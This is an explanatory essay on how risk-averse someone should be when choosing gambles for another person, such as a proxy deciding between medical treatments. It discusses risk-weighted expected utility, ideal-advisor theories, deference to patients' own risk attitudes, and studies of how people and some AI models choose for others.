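# Taking Risks on Behalf of Others When the Worst Outcome Is Catastrophic and Irreversible

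## What it means to choose a gamble for someone else

People often make choices whose risks fall on somebody else. A daughter consents to surgery for her unconscious father, a health ministry decides which drugs to pay for, and an engineer decides when a new machine is safe enough to sell. Each of them chooses a gamble, or prospect, which is an option with several possible outcomes and a probability for each. Philosophers and economists have long studied how people should choose gambles for themselves. The question of how they should choose gambles for others, and in particular how risk-averse they should be, is newer and has no settled answer.

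In *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022), the philosopher Johanna Thoma uses a medical case to introduce the problem of choosing a gamble for someone else. A patient has a life-threatening condition and must undergo one of two treatments. Neither changes the quality of her remaining years, and she values each of those years equally. Treatment 1 is certain to shorten her life by 2 years. Treatment 2 has a 10% chance of shortening it by 18 years and otherwise does not shorten it.

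Treatment 2 has a slightly smaller loss on average, since a tenth of 18 years is 1.8. A patient who goes by the average will take it. Another patient might prefer to give up 2 years to avoid the chance of losing 18. Both choices seem rational, at least at first sight, yet the two patients may agree about everything we would normally think relevant. They believe the same probabilities, and both hold that losing 18 years is exactly nine times as bad as losing 2. They differ only in their attitude to risk, meaning how much extra weight, if any, a person gives to the worse or better outcomes of a prospect, beyond their probabilities and values. So a relative choosing for the patient could know all the odds and exactly how much the patient values each outcome, and still not know which treatment to pick.

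### Caution about money and caution about wellbeing

The standard economic explanation of risk aversion, which does not apply to this case, is that money has diminishing returns, so each extra dollar does less for a person than the dollar before. *Risk Aversion and the Long Run* (Thoma 2019) gives the example of someone who owns $100 and whose utility (a number for how much she values having her money) is the square root of the amount. She is offered a coin toss in which she wins $200 or loses $100. If she declines, her utility stays at 10. If she accepts, it is equally likely to become √0 or √300, which averages about 8.66. She declines, although the bet would bring her $50 on average, because losing her last $100 would hurt her more than another $200 would help.

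This person need not mind risk as such. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) distinguishes the two motives using two coffee drinkers. One loves coffee but cannot tolerate more than one cup. The other enjoys the second cup as much as the first, but wants a very large upside before she will give up a guaranteed cup. Both prefer one cup to a coin toss between none and two, but only the second drinker is cautious about what she actually values.

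Diminishing returns also don't explain caution over small sums well. The economist Matthew Rabin proved that if they were the only reason for caution, someone who would refuse, at any level of wealth, a 50-50 bet to lose $100 or win $110 would also have to refuse a 50-50 bet to lose $1,000 or win any amount, which hardly anyone would do.

Thoma's patient resembles the drinker with the high tolerance. Each additional year is worth as much to her as the last, so if she accepts fewer expected years in exchange for certainty, she is averse to risk in wellbeing itself. Wellbeing here means how well her life goes for her, measured on a scale where equal steps are equal gains. Health economists try to build such a scale with quality-adjusted life-years, or QALYs, which count a year in poor health as a fraction of a year in good health. If the measure succeeds, losing two QALYs is exactly twice as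 bad as losing one, but that doesn't settle how cautious a person should be about risking them.

Expected utility theory, the orthodox account of rational choice, leaves little room for that question on its most natural reading. To find the expected utility of a prospect, one multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results:

EU = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

On this theory, a rational person picks the prospect with the highest total. If utility simply measures how much she values each outcome, Treatment 2 comes to −1.8 and Treatment 1 to −2, so anyone who values each year of her life equally must take Treatment 2. Read this way, the theory requires risk neutrality about value. Thoma notes that philosophers, including those who write about risky choices for others, often read it this way.

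A looser reading treats utility as a way to represent a person's choices. The patient who takes Treatment 1 then has a utility function on which losing 18 years is more than ten times as bad as losing 2, so her choice maximises expected utility after all. But this number no longer measures how bad she thinks the loss is, since she says it is nine times as bad. It combines what she values with how she feels about risk. Wilkinson, in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, therefore uses "value" for how good an outcome is and "utility" for the number that also reflects the attitude to risk.

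### A formula for attitudes to risk

Lara Buchak, a philosopher now at Princeton, prefers to give the attitude to risk a place of its own. In her theory of risk-weighted expected utility, a person has utilities, probabilities and also a risk function, r(p), which is the weight she gives to a probability p of doing at least so well. One ranks the outcomes from worst to best and calculates:

REU = u₁ + r(P₂)(u₂ − u₁) + r(P₃)(u₃ − u₂) + … + r(Pₙ)(uₙ − uₙ₋₁)

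Here u₁ is the utility of the worst outcome, P₂ is the probability of getting the second-worst outcome or something better, and so on up the ranking. The calculation starts with the least the person can get. It then adds each possible improvement, multiplied by the weight she gives to her chance of reaching it. If r(p) = p, the formula reduces to expected utility.

Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, describes someone with a dull, stable job worth 4 units of utility who could join a start-up instead. The start-up has a 20% chance of failing, which would leave her with 1 unit, a 50% chance of moderate success worth 4, a 29% chance of real success worth 6 and a 1% chance of great success worth 7. Its expected utility is 4.01, slightly more than the job's, so a risk-neutral person joins. Suppose instead that she weights each gain in utility by r(p) = p², where p is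 the probability of getting at least that much. She is sure of 1 unit. The next 3 units come with probability 0.8, which she weights at 0.64; the next 2 come with probability 0.3, weighted at 0.09; and the last unit has almost no weight. The total is about 3.10, so she keeps her job. With r(p) = √p, the weights rise above the probabilities and the total is about 4.88, so she joins.

In Thoma's case, Treatment 2 has only two possible outcomes. The worse one is −18, and with probability 0.9 the patient does 18 years better. The treatment's value is therefore −18 + 18 × r(0.9).

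| Attitude to risk | Risk function | Weight on losing 18 years | Value of Treatment 2 | Choice if Treatment 1 costs 2 years | Choice if Treatment 1 costs 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse | r(p) = p² | 0.19 | −3.42 | Treatment 1 | Treatment 1 |
| Risk-neutral | r(p) = p | 0.10 | −1.80 | Treatment 2 | Treatment 1 |
| Risk-seeking | r(p) = √p | 0.05 | −0.92 | Treatment 2 | Treatment 2 |

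The risk-averse patient treats a 10% chance of disaster roughly as a risk-neutral patient would treat a 19% chance, and she would give up as many as 3.42 years to avoid it. When Treatment 1 means giving up 2 years, as in the original case, the risk-neutral and risk-seeking patients both gamble, so their choices don't distinguish them. If it meant giving up only 1 year, the risk-neutral patient would take it, while the risk-seeking patient would still narrowly prefer to gamble.

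### Why several attitudes may be rational

The best-known evidence against a purely risk-neutral standard comes from a puzzle that the French economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. It involves two separate choices, each based on a draw from 100 tickets. In the first, the safe option pays $1 million on every ticket, while the risky option pays $1 million on 89 tickets, $5 million on ten and nothing on the last one. Most people choose the safe option. In the second, one option pays $1 million on eleven tickets and the other pays $5 million on ten, with nothing on the remaining tickets. Here most people choose the option that pays $5 million.

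No assignment of utilities makes both choices maximise expected utility. In each pair, 89 tickets pay the same whichever option one takes. The other eleven either all pay $1 million, or ten pay $5 million and one pays nothing. If the utility of nothing is zero, choosing the sure $1 million in the first pair implies that 0.11 times the utility of $1 million exceeds 0.10 times the utility of $5 million, and choosing the $5 million gamble in the second implies the reverse. Risk-weighted expected utility allows both choices. With r(p) = p² and utilities of 0 for nothing, 1 for $1 million and 2 for $5 million, the sure $1 million scores 1 and its alternative 0.9901, while ten tickets for $5 million score 0.02 and eleven tickets for $1 million score 0.0121.

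A review of Buchak's *Risk and Rationality* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews lists three responses to the popular choices that conflict with expected utility theory. One can give up the theory, call the choices irrational, or describe the outcomes more finely, for instance by counting the regret of ending up with nothing after turning down a sure million as worse than merely having nothing. Buchak gives up the theory. In a 2019 lecture at the Global Priorities Institute, she argued that utilities and probabilities do not settle what a person should do, because she must still decide how to weigh prudence (making sure that things cannot go too badly) against venturesomeness (keeping open the chance that they go very well). Averaging is one way to weigh them, and Buchak sees no reason to privilege it.

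Buchak does limit which attitudes to risk count as reasonable. Someone who never drives, for fear of an accident, may be consistent, and so rational in the decision theorist's minimal sense, but she gives the worst case far too much importance. Buchak calls such attitudes unreasonable. The range of reasonable attitudes is narrower than the range of rational ones, but it is still wide and has vague boundaries.

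Briggs (2020), in *Costs of abandoning the Sure-Thing Principle*, argues that people whose risk aversion violates that principle can go wrong when they make several choices in a row. Suppose a woman prefers gamble A to gamble B, and a friend offers her some information about how the gambles will turn out, with a small bonus for accepting it. She foresees that, whatever she learns, she will then want B. So she refuses the offer and takes A, though accepting it and sticking with A would have left her better off however the gambles turned out. Buchak, in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, replies that a person who makes a plan and keeps to it avoids this loss, and that if she cannot bind her later self, the better plan was never open to her at any one moment. This reply seems fair, but it makes the defence of risk aversion depend on a contested view of what a person can decide in advance.

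Richard Pettigrew objects that the risk-averse person's valuations are bad estimates. Suppose one bet pays 100 on heads and nothing on tails, and a second pays nothing on heads and 100 on tails. A risk-averse person with r(p) = p² values each bet at 25. One will turn out to be worth 100 and the other 0, so her squared errors add up to 6,250 however the coin lands, compared with 5,000 for a risk-neutral person, who values each bet at 50. Buchak answers that a decision theory should rank options, and that someone who cares more about bad outcomes has no reason to count all errors equally. She concedes that her theory cannot describe people as simply trying to estimate accurately what their options are worth. *Risk writ large* (Thoma and Weisberg, 2017) also challenges the theory's founding example, the Allais gambles. It argues that on one natural way of describing the gambles in full, the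 model in Buchak's book turns out to be risk-seeking.

The long-run objection probably matters most in practice. The economist Paul Samuelson once offered a colleague an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. The colleague refused, but said he would take a hundred such bets. *Risk Aversion and the Long Run* shows that Buchak's formula can account for both answers. If he values every dollar equally and r(p) = p², one bet is worth −$25 to him and a hundred are worth about $4,005. But a lifetime is itself a long series of gambles, so Thoma argues that someone who evaluates her choices as parts of one plan will choose almost exactly as a risk-neutral person would. Wilkinson replies that there are large exceptions, including decisions with particularly high stakes and decisions near the end of life. A patient who may lose 18 years plausibly faces one or both kinds of decision.

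A reader who finds these drawbacks too serious still faces the question of how to choose for others. Thoma describes other models that allow for different attitudes to risk, including the looser reading of expected utility and theories on which people value chances, or dislike riskiness, for their own sake. Someone who thinks that only risk neutrality is rational may still have to choose for a patient who is not risk-neutral.

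### Who is choosing, and by whose attitude

Choosing "on behalf of" someone can mean two things. A proxy makes a choice that the person would ordinarily have made themselves, as when a daughter decides for her unconscious father, perhaps following instructions he gave earlier. A policy-maker acts in people's interests on a matter that was never theirs to decide, such as which treatments a public health service will fund. Thoma suggests that the duty to follow a person's own attitude to risk may well be stronger for a proxy than for a policy-maker, because the proxy is standing in for that person.

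If 10,000 patients face the risks of Treatment 2 independently, a ministry that funds it can expect them to lose close to 18,000 years of life in total, compared with 20,000 under Treatment 1. The policy-maker therefore faces hardly any uncertainty about the total, even though each patient still takes the gamble once.

Health policy analysts often measure quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) by asking people to compare states of health with no risk involved, and then recommend whatever yields the most QALYs in expectation. This applies risk neutrality to every patient, whatever their own attitudes to risk, and analysts seldom argue for doing so.

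To isolate the problem, Thoma considers a chooser who acts for a single patient, agrees with her about the probabilities and the value of each outcome, and knows her attitude to risk. She finds three main answers:

- **Permissive.** The chooser may apply any rational attitude to risk, including her own.
- **Required.** The chooser must apply one particular attitude, whatever she or the patient happens to feel. Risk neutrality is one candidate, and the most cautious reasonable attitude is another.
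- **Deferential.** The chooser must apply the patient's own attitude, or her best guess at it after a reasonable effort to find out.

Suppose the patient has r(p) = p² and her son, who must decide, has r(p) = √p. The permissive answer lets him gamble on Treatment 2, because that is how he approaches risk, or choose Treatment 1. A rule requiring risk neutrality commits him to Treatment 2. Deference and a rule requiring caution both commit him to Treatment 1, but only deference does so because of his mother's own attitude to risk. Deference can also require a gamble. If the mother were the risk-seeker and Treatment 1 shortened her life by only a year, a deferential son would have to gamble with 18 years of her life, which a risk-neutral rule would forbid.

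If only one attitude to risk is rational, the permissive answer becomes the same as requiring that attitude, but we must still choose between requiring it and deferring to the patient. Mixed views are also possible. Buchak's risk principle defers to the other person's attitude when the chooser knows it and requires caution when she does not. Zhou (2026), in *Taking Risks on Behalf of Others*, a Princeton student thesis on regulating medical uses of AI, also defers to known attitudes. When attitudes are unknown, Zhou's answer depends on how many people a decision affects and how often it recurs. In a July 2026 conference talk, Buchak (2026) proposed treating risky choice for another person as closely tied to the problem of sharing benefits and burdens among different people, with a single schema for known and unknown attitudes.

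How people choose for others gives little guidance on how they should. Thoma cites a meta-analysis by Evan Polman and Kaiyang Wu, which found that the decisions people make for others have little to do with what they predict those others would decide. People are sometimes more cautious when choosing for others than for themselves, and sometimes less. A better test may be what a fully informed, rational advisor who cared only for the patient would recommend.

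## What an ideal advisor would recommend

People often want things that turn out badly for them because they don't know enough. According to ideal-advisor theories, what is good for a person depends on what she would want for herself if she knew all the facts and reasoned well. A guardian or official choosing on someone's behalf can use this as a standard and pick what that idealized version of the person would advise.

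Peter Railton gave one of the best-known versions of the ideal-advisor account in "Moral Realism", the 1986 essay that opens his *Facts, Values, and Norms* (2003). He starts with an actual person, A, and imagines A+, a version of A with unlimited powers of thought and imagination, complete knowledge of A's body, mind, history and surroundings, and faultless instrumental rationality (skill at finding means to one's ends). We then ask what A+ would want herself to want if she were in A's position. Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill abroad and craves milk. Lonnie doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. Lonnie-Plus knows this and would want Lonnie to want clear fluids. On Railton's account, clear fluids are therefore good for Lonnie and milk is not, even though he craves it.

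A+ advises A rather than setting an example for A to follow. Michael Smith, whose book *The Moral Problem* (1994) gives a similar account of what people have reason to do, illustrates the difference with a squash player who has just lost badly. He is so angry that he will probably hit his opponent if he walks over to shake hands. A fully rational version of him would not be angry and would shake hands, but would advise the actual player to leave the court. Similarly, an advisor who could face a bad medical outcome calmly might not want a frightened patient to risk it.

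The main objections concern how much the advisor has to know. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the approach is unworkable. To compare two lives fairly, the advisor must know what each is like from the inside, and nobody can know some lives in that way while also knowing the others. Part of what it is like to grow up in a closed religious community, for instance, is never having experienced the alternatives. Even if the advisor could live each life in turn, forget it before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end, she would remember many verdicts from people with different tastes and loyalties, and would need some further way to decide among them. Connie Rosati, whose 1995 paper Norlin (1995) reviewed, raises a similar doubt and also argues that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. Someone with so much knowledge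 may have changed too much for her wishes to carry any authority with the person she advises.

These are serious problems for anyone trying to say which life would be best for a person. They matter much less in Thoma's medical case, where only the length of the patient's life is in doubt. If the standard still fails to settle that case, we should attribute the failure to the risk.

### What the advisor may know

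Suppose first that the advisor knows everything, including how Treatment 2 would turn out for this particular patient. She would recommend Treatment 2 to the nine patients in ten who would lose nothing by it and Treatment 1 to the tenth. Nobody can follow this advice, because nobody can tell who the tenth patient is. A guardian who guesses what the advisor would say and acts on the most likely answer will choose Treatment 2 however large the possible loss. If the possible loss were 40 years instead of 18, the advisor would still recommend Treatment 2 nine times out of ten.

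Frank Jackson described a sharper version of this difficulty in 1991. A doctor has three drugs for a patient's skin complaint. Drug A will relieve it but not completely cure it. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but the doctor cannot find out which. An all-knowing advisor would recommend whichever of B and C is the cure, but any sensible doctor in this position would prescribe A.

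So the advisor has to share the chooser's uncertainty. She knows how the treatments work, what each outcome would be like for the patient, and how probable each one is on the best available evidence, but not which one will happen. She can still correct the sort of mistake Lonnie makes.

Once we restrict her knowledge in this way, Railton's definition no longer yields a single answer. If rational people can weigh the same gamble differently, there are several possible versions of his A+ who differ only in their attitude to risk, and none of them has a defect of instrumental rationality. Railton does not mention attitudes to risk in his definition, and he does not need to when A+ has complete knowledge. Smith expects fully rational people to converge on the same desires. The problem would disappear if they also converged on one attitude to risk, but Buchak and others deny that they would.

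### Whose attitude to risk?

Suppose the patient is cautious, with r(p) = p², but would become risk-neutral if she thought harder about it. Her wise and devoted aunt is bold, with r(p) = √p. The advice depends on which of these attitudes the advisor uses.

| Whose attitude the advisor uses | Attitude in this example | Advice if Treatment 1 costs 2 years | Advice if Treatment 1 costs 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|
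| The advisor's own (the aunt) | Risk-seeking | Treatment 2 | Treatment 2 |
| The patient's actual attitude | Risk-averse | Treatment 1 | Treatment 1 |
| The patient's attitude on reflection | Risk-neutral | Treatment 2 | Treatment 1 |
| None | None | No advice | No advice |

If the advisor uses her own attitude to risk, her advice depends on who she happens to be. Another aunt who is just as informed, rational and devoted might be cautious, and the description of an ideal advisor gives us no reason to prefer one aunt to the other.

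Railton's A+ is an idealised version of the patient, so it seems natural for A+ to keep the patient's attitude to risk. Railton holds that facts about Lonnie, such as his dehydration, make clear fluids good for him, and that Lonnie-Plus merely notices these facts. A patient's caution could be another such fact. Philosophy and Medicine's *Should doctors take more risks when treating risk-seeking patients?* describes the philosopher Makins's argument that doctors should consider patients' attitudes to risk as well as their preferences about outcomes. But Lonnie's craving for milk was also a fact about him, and Lonnie-Plus advised against drinking it. To decide whether A+ should keep the patient's caution, we would need to know whether caution is more like Lonnie's constitution or his craving.

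The advisor could instead use the attitude the patient would have on reflection, and so keep her caution only if it survives scrutiny. But different courses of reflection may lead her to different attitudes. She may settle on caution if she begins by talking to the family of someone who lost 18 years, but on neutrality if she begins with the arguments for averaging. This is Sobel's problem on a smaller scale. It is worse on what *On the limits of idealized values* calls idealizing subjectivism, the view that a person's idealised attitudes make things valuable for her rather than just detect existing value. On that view, no independent fact about which treatment is better could show which course of reflection to trust.

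An advisor who adds up expected wellbeing is still taking an attitude to risk, because averaging is itself one of the attitudes, r(p) = p, and needs a defence like the rest. An advisor with no attitude could rank two options only when every attitude ranks them the same way. She could reject Treatment 1 if it meant giving up more than 18 years, but she would have no advice to give if it meant giving up anything between zero and 18 years.

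Buchak's own work on risky choices for others starts from fairness rather than advice. Thoma reports that an unpublished 2021 paper by Buchak treats such a choice as a problem of justice among the patient's possible future selves. Of ten equally likely future selves, Treatment 2 would leave nine unharmed and take 18 years from the tenth. An advisor who cares about all ten must decide how much priority to give the worst off. This restates the question about risk as one on which most people already have some opinion.

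### When reasonable attitudes disagree

There may be no fact about which treatment is better for the patient. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* reports that Jacob Nebel and Buchak take this view in a 2021 handout. On their account, when reasonable attitudes to risk lead to different rankings of two gambles, it is indeterminate which gamble is better for the person, whatever her own attitude to risk.

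Suppose the reasonable attitudes to risk run from neutrality to r(p) = p². Treatment 1 is then better for the patient if it means giving up less than 1.8 years, and Treatment 2 is better if Treatment 1 means giving up more than 3.42. Between those two figures, neither treatment is better, as in Thoma's original case, where the patient would give up 2 years. Both figures are imprecise because the limits of reasonable attitudes are vague.

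This is different from saying that the two treatments are equally good. If they were, reducing the loss under Treatment 1 from 2 years to 23 months would make Treatment 1 the better choice. On Nebel and Buchak's account, Treatment 1 with a loss of 23 months is still neither better nor worse than Treatment 2, although it is plainly better than Treatment 1 with a loss of 2 years.

This kind of indeterminacy can cause trouble when choices come one after another. Suppose a guardian has agreed to a form of Treatment 1 in which the patient gives up 2 years. The guardian could switch to Treatment 2, and later to a form of Treatment 1 in which the patient gives up 3 years. Neither switch is determinately worse for the patient, but together they make her certain to lose an extra year. The guardian can avoid this by keeping track of the options already turned down, or by settling on a policy at the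 start.

Inside the gap, an advisor who cares only about the patient's good has nothing to recommend to the chooser. Thoma concludes that if attitudes to risk are only ways of pursuing one's ends, a chooser who applies any reasonable attitude is pursuing the patient's good. The chooser might still have to follow the patient's own attitude out of respect for her, but not because doing so would benefit her. Buchak has not always taken this view. Thoma cites Buchak's 2017 article on HIV cure studies for the claim that a person's attitude to risk helps to determine which gambles are in that person's interest.

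Of the answers so far, indeterminacy fits the ideal-advisor standard best, because the standard itself contains no attitude to risk. But it implies that even if a clear-headed, well-informed patient prefers the gamble, it is no better for her than the alternative. Anyone who agrees with Rosati that a person's good must connect with what she cares about will find that hard to believe.

### Correcting mistakes about risk

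An ideal advisor would not copy a patient's mistakes, and some apparent attitudes to risk may be mistakes. Our cautious patient gives a 10% chance of disaster a weight of 0.19, perhaps because she cares a great deal about the worst case, or perhaps because she has a poor grasp of what 10% means. In 1992 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman estimated from people's choices how much weight they typically give to different probabilities, and on their formula a 10% chance of a loss has a weight of about 0.17. Their theory, prospect theory, describes how people choose, not how they should choose. Considered caution and a common distortion can therefore produce almost the same weight, and an advisor can't tell from the patient's choice of Treatment 1 which of them led to it.

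The advisor would need other evidence. She could draw a hundred figures, colour in the ten who lose 18 years under Treatment 2, and see whether the patient changes her mind. She could also describe the options in terms of years remaining instead of years lost. If the patient has 20 years left, Treatment 1 gives her 18 years for certain, while Treatment 2 gives her a 90% chance of 20 years and a 10% chance of 2. A patient who picks Treatment 1 when she hears about years lost and Treatment 2 when she hears about years remaining has no settled attitude for an advisor to follow.

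Health economists face this problem even when they only want to measure how much people value an outcome. In the standard gamble, a patient compares living in poor health with a gamble between full health and death. Suppose she is indifferent when the chance of full health is 90%. If death has a value of 0 and full health a value of 1, expected utility theory puts the value of her present state at 0.9. But if her risk function is r(p) = p², the gamble is worth only 0.81 to her, and so is her state of health. Thoma points out that the standard gamble measures value properly only if people are risk-neutral.

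In "debiased" welfare analysis, the analyst uses prospect theory to separate people's utilities from the probability weights that also shape their choices, then recommends the option with the highest expected utility. Removing the weights is hard to object to when measuring utilities, since otherwise we misjudge how bad a patient finds her condition. But leaving them out of the recommendation replaces her caution with neutrality toward risk, which requires a separate argument that her caution was a mistake.

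Thoma's *Merely means paternalist?* is about whether the analyst who follows this practice overrides only people's choice of means or also what they want for its own sake. Her distinction in *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* suggests that the answer depends on the person. Overriding a patient's caution leaves her ends alone if caution is just her way of pursuing more years of life, but it denies her something she wants if she values security for itself.

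*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024), which considers whether AI assistants should share their users' attitudes to risk, illustrates the same difference with a cautious saver who discovers that her financial advisor has placed her retirement savings on an extremely risky bet that could have lost her everything. Suppose the bet paid off. If attitudes to risk matter only for their results, she has little to complain about, and if her own attitude rests on errors of reasoning, she may be better off with an advisor who doesn't share it. But if her caution is part of who she is as an agent, she has a complaint even though she is richer. Dread is simpler, because an advisor with any attitude to risk should count it. If the patient would lie awake for months worrying about Treatment 2, those months are part of how the treatment would go for her.

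### How real advisors choose

Real advisors know less than the ideal one and have interests of their own. Pavel Atanasov combined 28 effects from 18 studies, with 4,784 participants, in a meta-analysis whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *We are more risk-averse for other people*. Overall, people chose slightly more cautiously for others than for themselves, by 0.15 standard deviations. The difference came from choices with possible losses, where it was 0.33. Where people could only gain, it was −0.06, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The extra caution also looked greater when chooser and recipient had a reciprocal relationship (0.33, against 0.11 without one), though that contrast could easily be chance. Atanasov suggests that choosers care more about avoiding blame for losses than about earning credit for gains.

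Polman and Wu's later meta-analysis found no such consistent shift. Social norms may explain part of the variation. In *I can take the risk, but you should be safe*, Stone, Choi and colleagues (2013) gave 270 students twelve everyday dilemmas, eight about physical safety and four about romance. Some students decided for themselves, some decided for a friend, and some predicted what the friend would do. Those who decided for a friend took fewer risks with safety and more with romance than those who decided for themselves. The predictions did not differ from what students chose for themselves, so mistaken beliefs about the friend cannot explain the pattern.

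In a pretest, Stone and colleagues had asked 309 other students how they would behave and how their "ideal self" would. The ideal self took the risky option in 30% of the safety dilemmas and the actual self in 43%. In the romantic dilemmas, the figures were 63% and 34%. People seem to choose for a friend roughly as they would like to choose for themselves, which is a little like using the attitude a person would have on reflection. But the students also expected their social group to approve of the same choices, so a wish to do the respectable thing would explain the results equally well. The ideals were also those of the choosers, not of their friends.

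*I Choose For You* (2026) separates studies in which the chooser has some of her own money at stake from those in which she has none, and argues that the incentives in the former shape researchers' conclusions. Of the studies it reviews, one found people less risk-averse when choosing for others, another found them more so, and a third found no difference until participants learned how risk-averse the rest of their group was, after which they chose more cautiously for the group.

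Even people who try to use someone else's attitude to risk have trouble identifying it. Leuermann and Roth (2012), in *Does good advice come cheap?*, asked members of the public and financial professionals to assess strangers' risk attitudes from personal details or photographs. Participants relied mainly on the stranger's gender and self-described attitude, but they also used their own attitude as a reference point. On average, they thought themselves more tolerant of risk than the stranger.

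*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) finds comparable shifts in language models. Opus is most cautious when it chooses for a person, less cautious for itself, and least cautious for another AI. Gemini and GLM are also more cautious for a user, but they are equally cautious with their own tokens and another AI's. The paper presents this as evidence of how models represent the preferences of those they choose for, but it could equally reflect a norm of being careful with other people's interests, as with Stone's students.

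We cannot learn from most of these experiments how cautious a chooser ought to be. If people are slightly more cautious with other people's losses, that may be because they owe others more caution or because they fear blame, and we can't tell which from the size of the effect. Thoma observes that of the three main answers, only the permissive one avoids the conclusion that people regularly fail in their obligations. This is weak support for the permissive answer, because people do regularly fail in many of their obligations.

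The experiments can, however, weaken an argument that relies on intuition. The philosopher Luc Bovens thinks a chooser may reasonably be more cautious than the person affected would be, because the chooser would feel responsible if things went badly. If Atanasov is right about blame, the sense that caution is appropriate may come partly from choosers' wish to protect themselves, which an advisor who cared only for the patient would ignore. Thoma adds that a chooser who counts her own feelings among the outcomes is no longer choosing purely on the patient's behalf.

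Given Leuermann and Roth's result, a son who wants to follow his mother's attitude to risk but relies on his general impression of her will probably guess an attitude too close to his own. He would do better to ask her while she can still answer.

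## Deferring to the person's own attitude to risk

Suppose the son does ask, and his mother tells him that she would rather lose 2 years for certain than run a 10% risk of losing 18. She then falls unconscious. Deference requires him to choose Treatment 1, even if he would take the risk in her position. Most people would probably think badly of him if he ignored her answer, but they might disagree about whether he had acted against her interests or had failed to respect her without harming her.

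### The arguments from interest and autonomy

Doctors already defer to patients about how good or bad the possible outcomes are. In *Patients, doctors and risk attitudes*, Makins (2023) argues that the same reasons support deferring to patients' attitudes to risk. He imagines a doctor who cannot tell which of two invented diseases a patient has. Examplitis is mostly harmless, while caseopathy is severely disabling. The only drug available cures caseopathy, does nothing for examplitis and has unpleasant side effects for everyone who takes it.

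The patient's attitude to risk affects how likely caseopathy must be before she wants the drug. Suppose the side effects would reduce her wellbeing by 2 units and untreated caseopathy would reduce it by 10. If she is risk-neutral, she wants the drug once the chance of caseopathy exceeds 20%. That threshold falls to about 11% if she is risk-averse with r(p) = p², and rises to 36% if she is risk-seeking with r(p) = √p. A bold doctor who follows his own attitude to risk will therefore leave untreated some cautious patients who would have wanted the drug. Makins cites several studies in which doctors' own attitudes to risk affected their clinical decisions.

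His argument from interest has two versions. In the first, a person's wellbeing consists in getting what she prefers, so if she prefers the less risky option, it is better for her. In the second, her preferences are only good evidence of what is good for her, because she is in the best position to judge. The second version seems weaker for risk than for outcomes. A patient who knows her own life well is a good judge of how bad it would be to lose a year of it. It is less obvious that this knowledge makes her a good judge of how much a 10% chance should count, since it is the same 10% for everyone.

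The argument from autonomy applies whether or not caution is good for the patient. She has a right to make her own decisions, and when she can't, a doctor can still respect that right by choosing roughly as she would have chosen. Her attitude to risk would have helped determine that choice, so a doctor who substitutes another attitude is no longer approximating her decision. Makins points out that advance directives, in which people say how they want doctors to treat them if they lose the capacity to decide, carry legal weight even when the wishes seem imprudent. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* discusses similar views from Hecht, who thinks that failing to defer is objectionably paternalistic, and Jonker, who would defer unless the person's choices clearly go against her own interests.

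In the United Kingdom, doctors must involve patients in decisions and obtain their consent, so they seldom give or withhold a treatment on their own authority. A commentator replied to Makins in the same journal that his claim therefore reduces to the narrower one that doctors should consider a patient's attitude to risk when they choose which options to discuss with her. This still leaves doctors with a good deal of power, since a patient can't choose a risky treatment that her doctor has left out.

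British courts already make some allowance for patients who accept risks. In the 2015 *Montgomery* case, the UK Supreme Court held that doctors must tell patients about any risk that a reasonable person in the patient's position, or this particular patient, would think significant. According to *Ten years on*, a guide to the later law, healthcare professionals may take into account a particular patient's willingness to run risks. Its examples are a stoical patient who tolerates pain well and a mother who values a vaginal birth enough to accept the dangers. But both examples involve unusual views about outcomes, since the stoic minds pain less than other people do and the mother cares more about how she gives birth. They therefore don't settle whether a court would protect an attitude to risk that is independent of such views.

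### What the patient thinks of her own caution

Makins thinks doctors should defer to the attitude to risk that a patient wants to have, even when it differs from the one she actually has. He describes one person who always makes the safe choice about health and dislikes this trait, because it rules out benefits that require some risk. Another is a habitual gambler who takes chances with everything, including his health, and considers himself foolhardy. Makins thinks it would be a mistake for doctors to defer to either person's actual attitude.

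He supports this with the philosopher Gerald Dworkin's account of autonomy as the capacity to reflect on one's own preferences and to accept or try to change them. He also gives the example of a smoker who is trying to quit but badly wants a cigarette. Satisfying this desire doesn't seem to be in the smoker's interests.

Makins quotes Railton in support, and when we apply their proposals to risk, both have the weakness that reflection may lead the same patient to different attitudes. A more practical difficulty is that the person who regrets being so cautious might like to become someone who takes chances, but not want a surgeon to take them in this operation. Thoma notes the opposite possibility, that a cautious person might welcome or at least tolerate a more daring representative. Some people presumably hire a broker or a lawyer for this reason. So a chooser most needs to know which attitude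 the person wants others to use when they act for her. This may differ from both the attitude she has and the one she would like to have, and few patients will have thought about it.

### Whether caution is an end or a means

The argument from interest works only if a gamble is worse for a cautious patient than for a neutral one. Thoma tests this with a case like that of the saver whose advisor's risky bet paid off. Suppose the son picks Treatment 2 against his mother's wishes, and she is lucky and loses no years. Thoma asks whether he failed to serve her ends in any sense.

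Orri Stefánsson and Richard Bradley hold that people have desires about chances as well as outcomes, and that an attitude to risk is a pattern in those desires. A risk-neutral person minds a 10% chance of losing 18 years exactly a tenth as much as losing them for certain. The mother minds the chance more than that, whether or not the loss ever happens. On their view, her son has therefore exposed her to something she wanted to avoid. Paul Weirich reaches a similar conclusion by allowing that a person may dislike an option's riskiness for its own sake, as well as caring about its outcomes.

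If attitudes to risk are desires of this kind, the usual arguments for deference apply to them. People may defer to a patient's desires because they think her wellbeing consists in getting what she wants, because they think her desires are good evidence of her wellbeing, or out of respect. None of these is a reason to leave out her desires about chances.

On Buchak's theory, the mother's utilities include everything she cares about for its own sake, and her risk function describes only how she pursues it. Her son pursued the same aim, more years of life, in another reasonable way. He was still serving her ends, so the argument from interest gives him no reason to defer to her attitude to risk.

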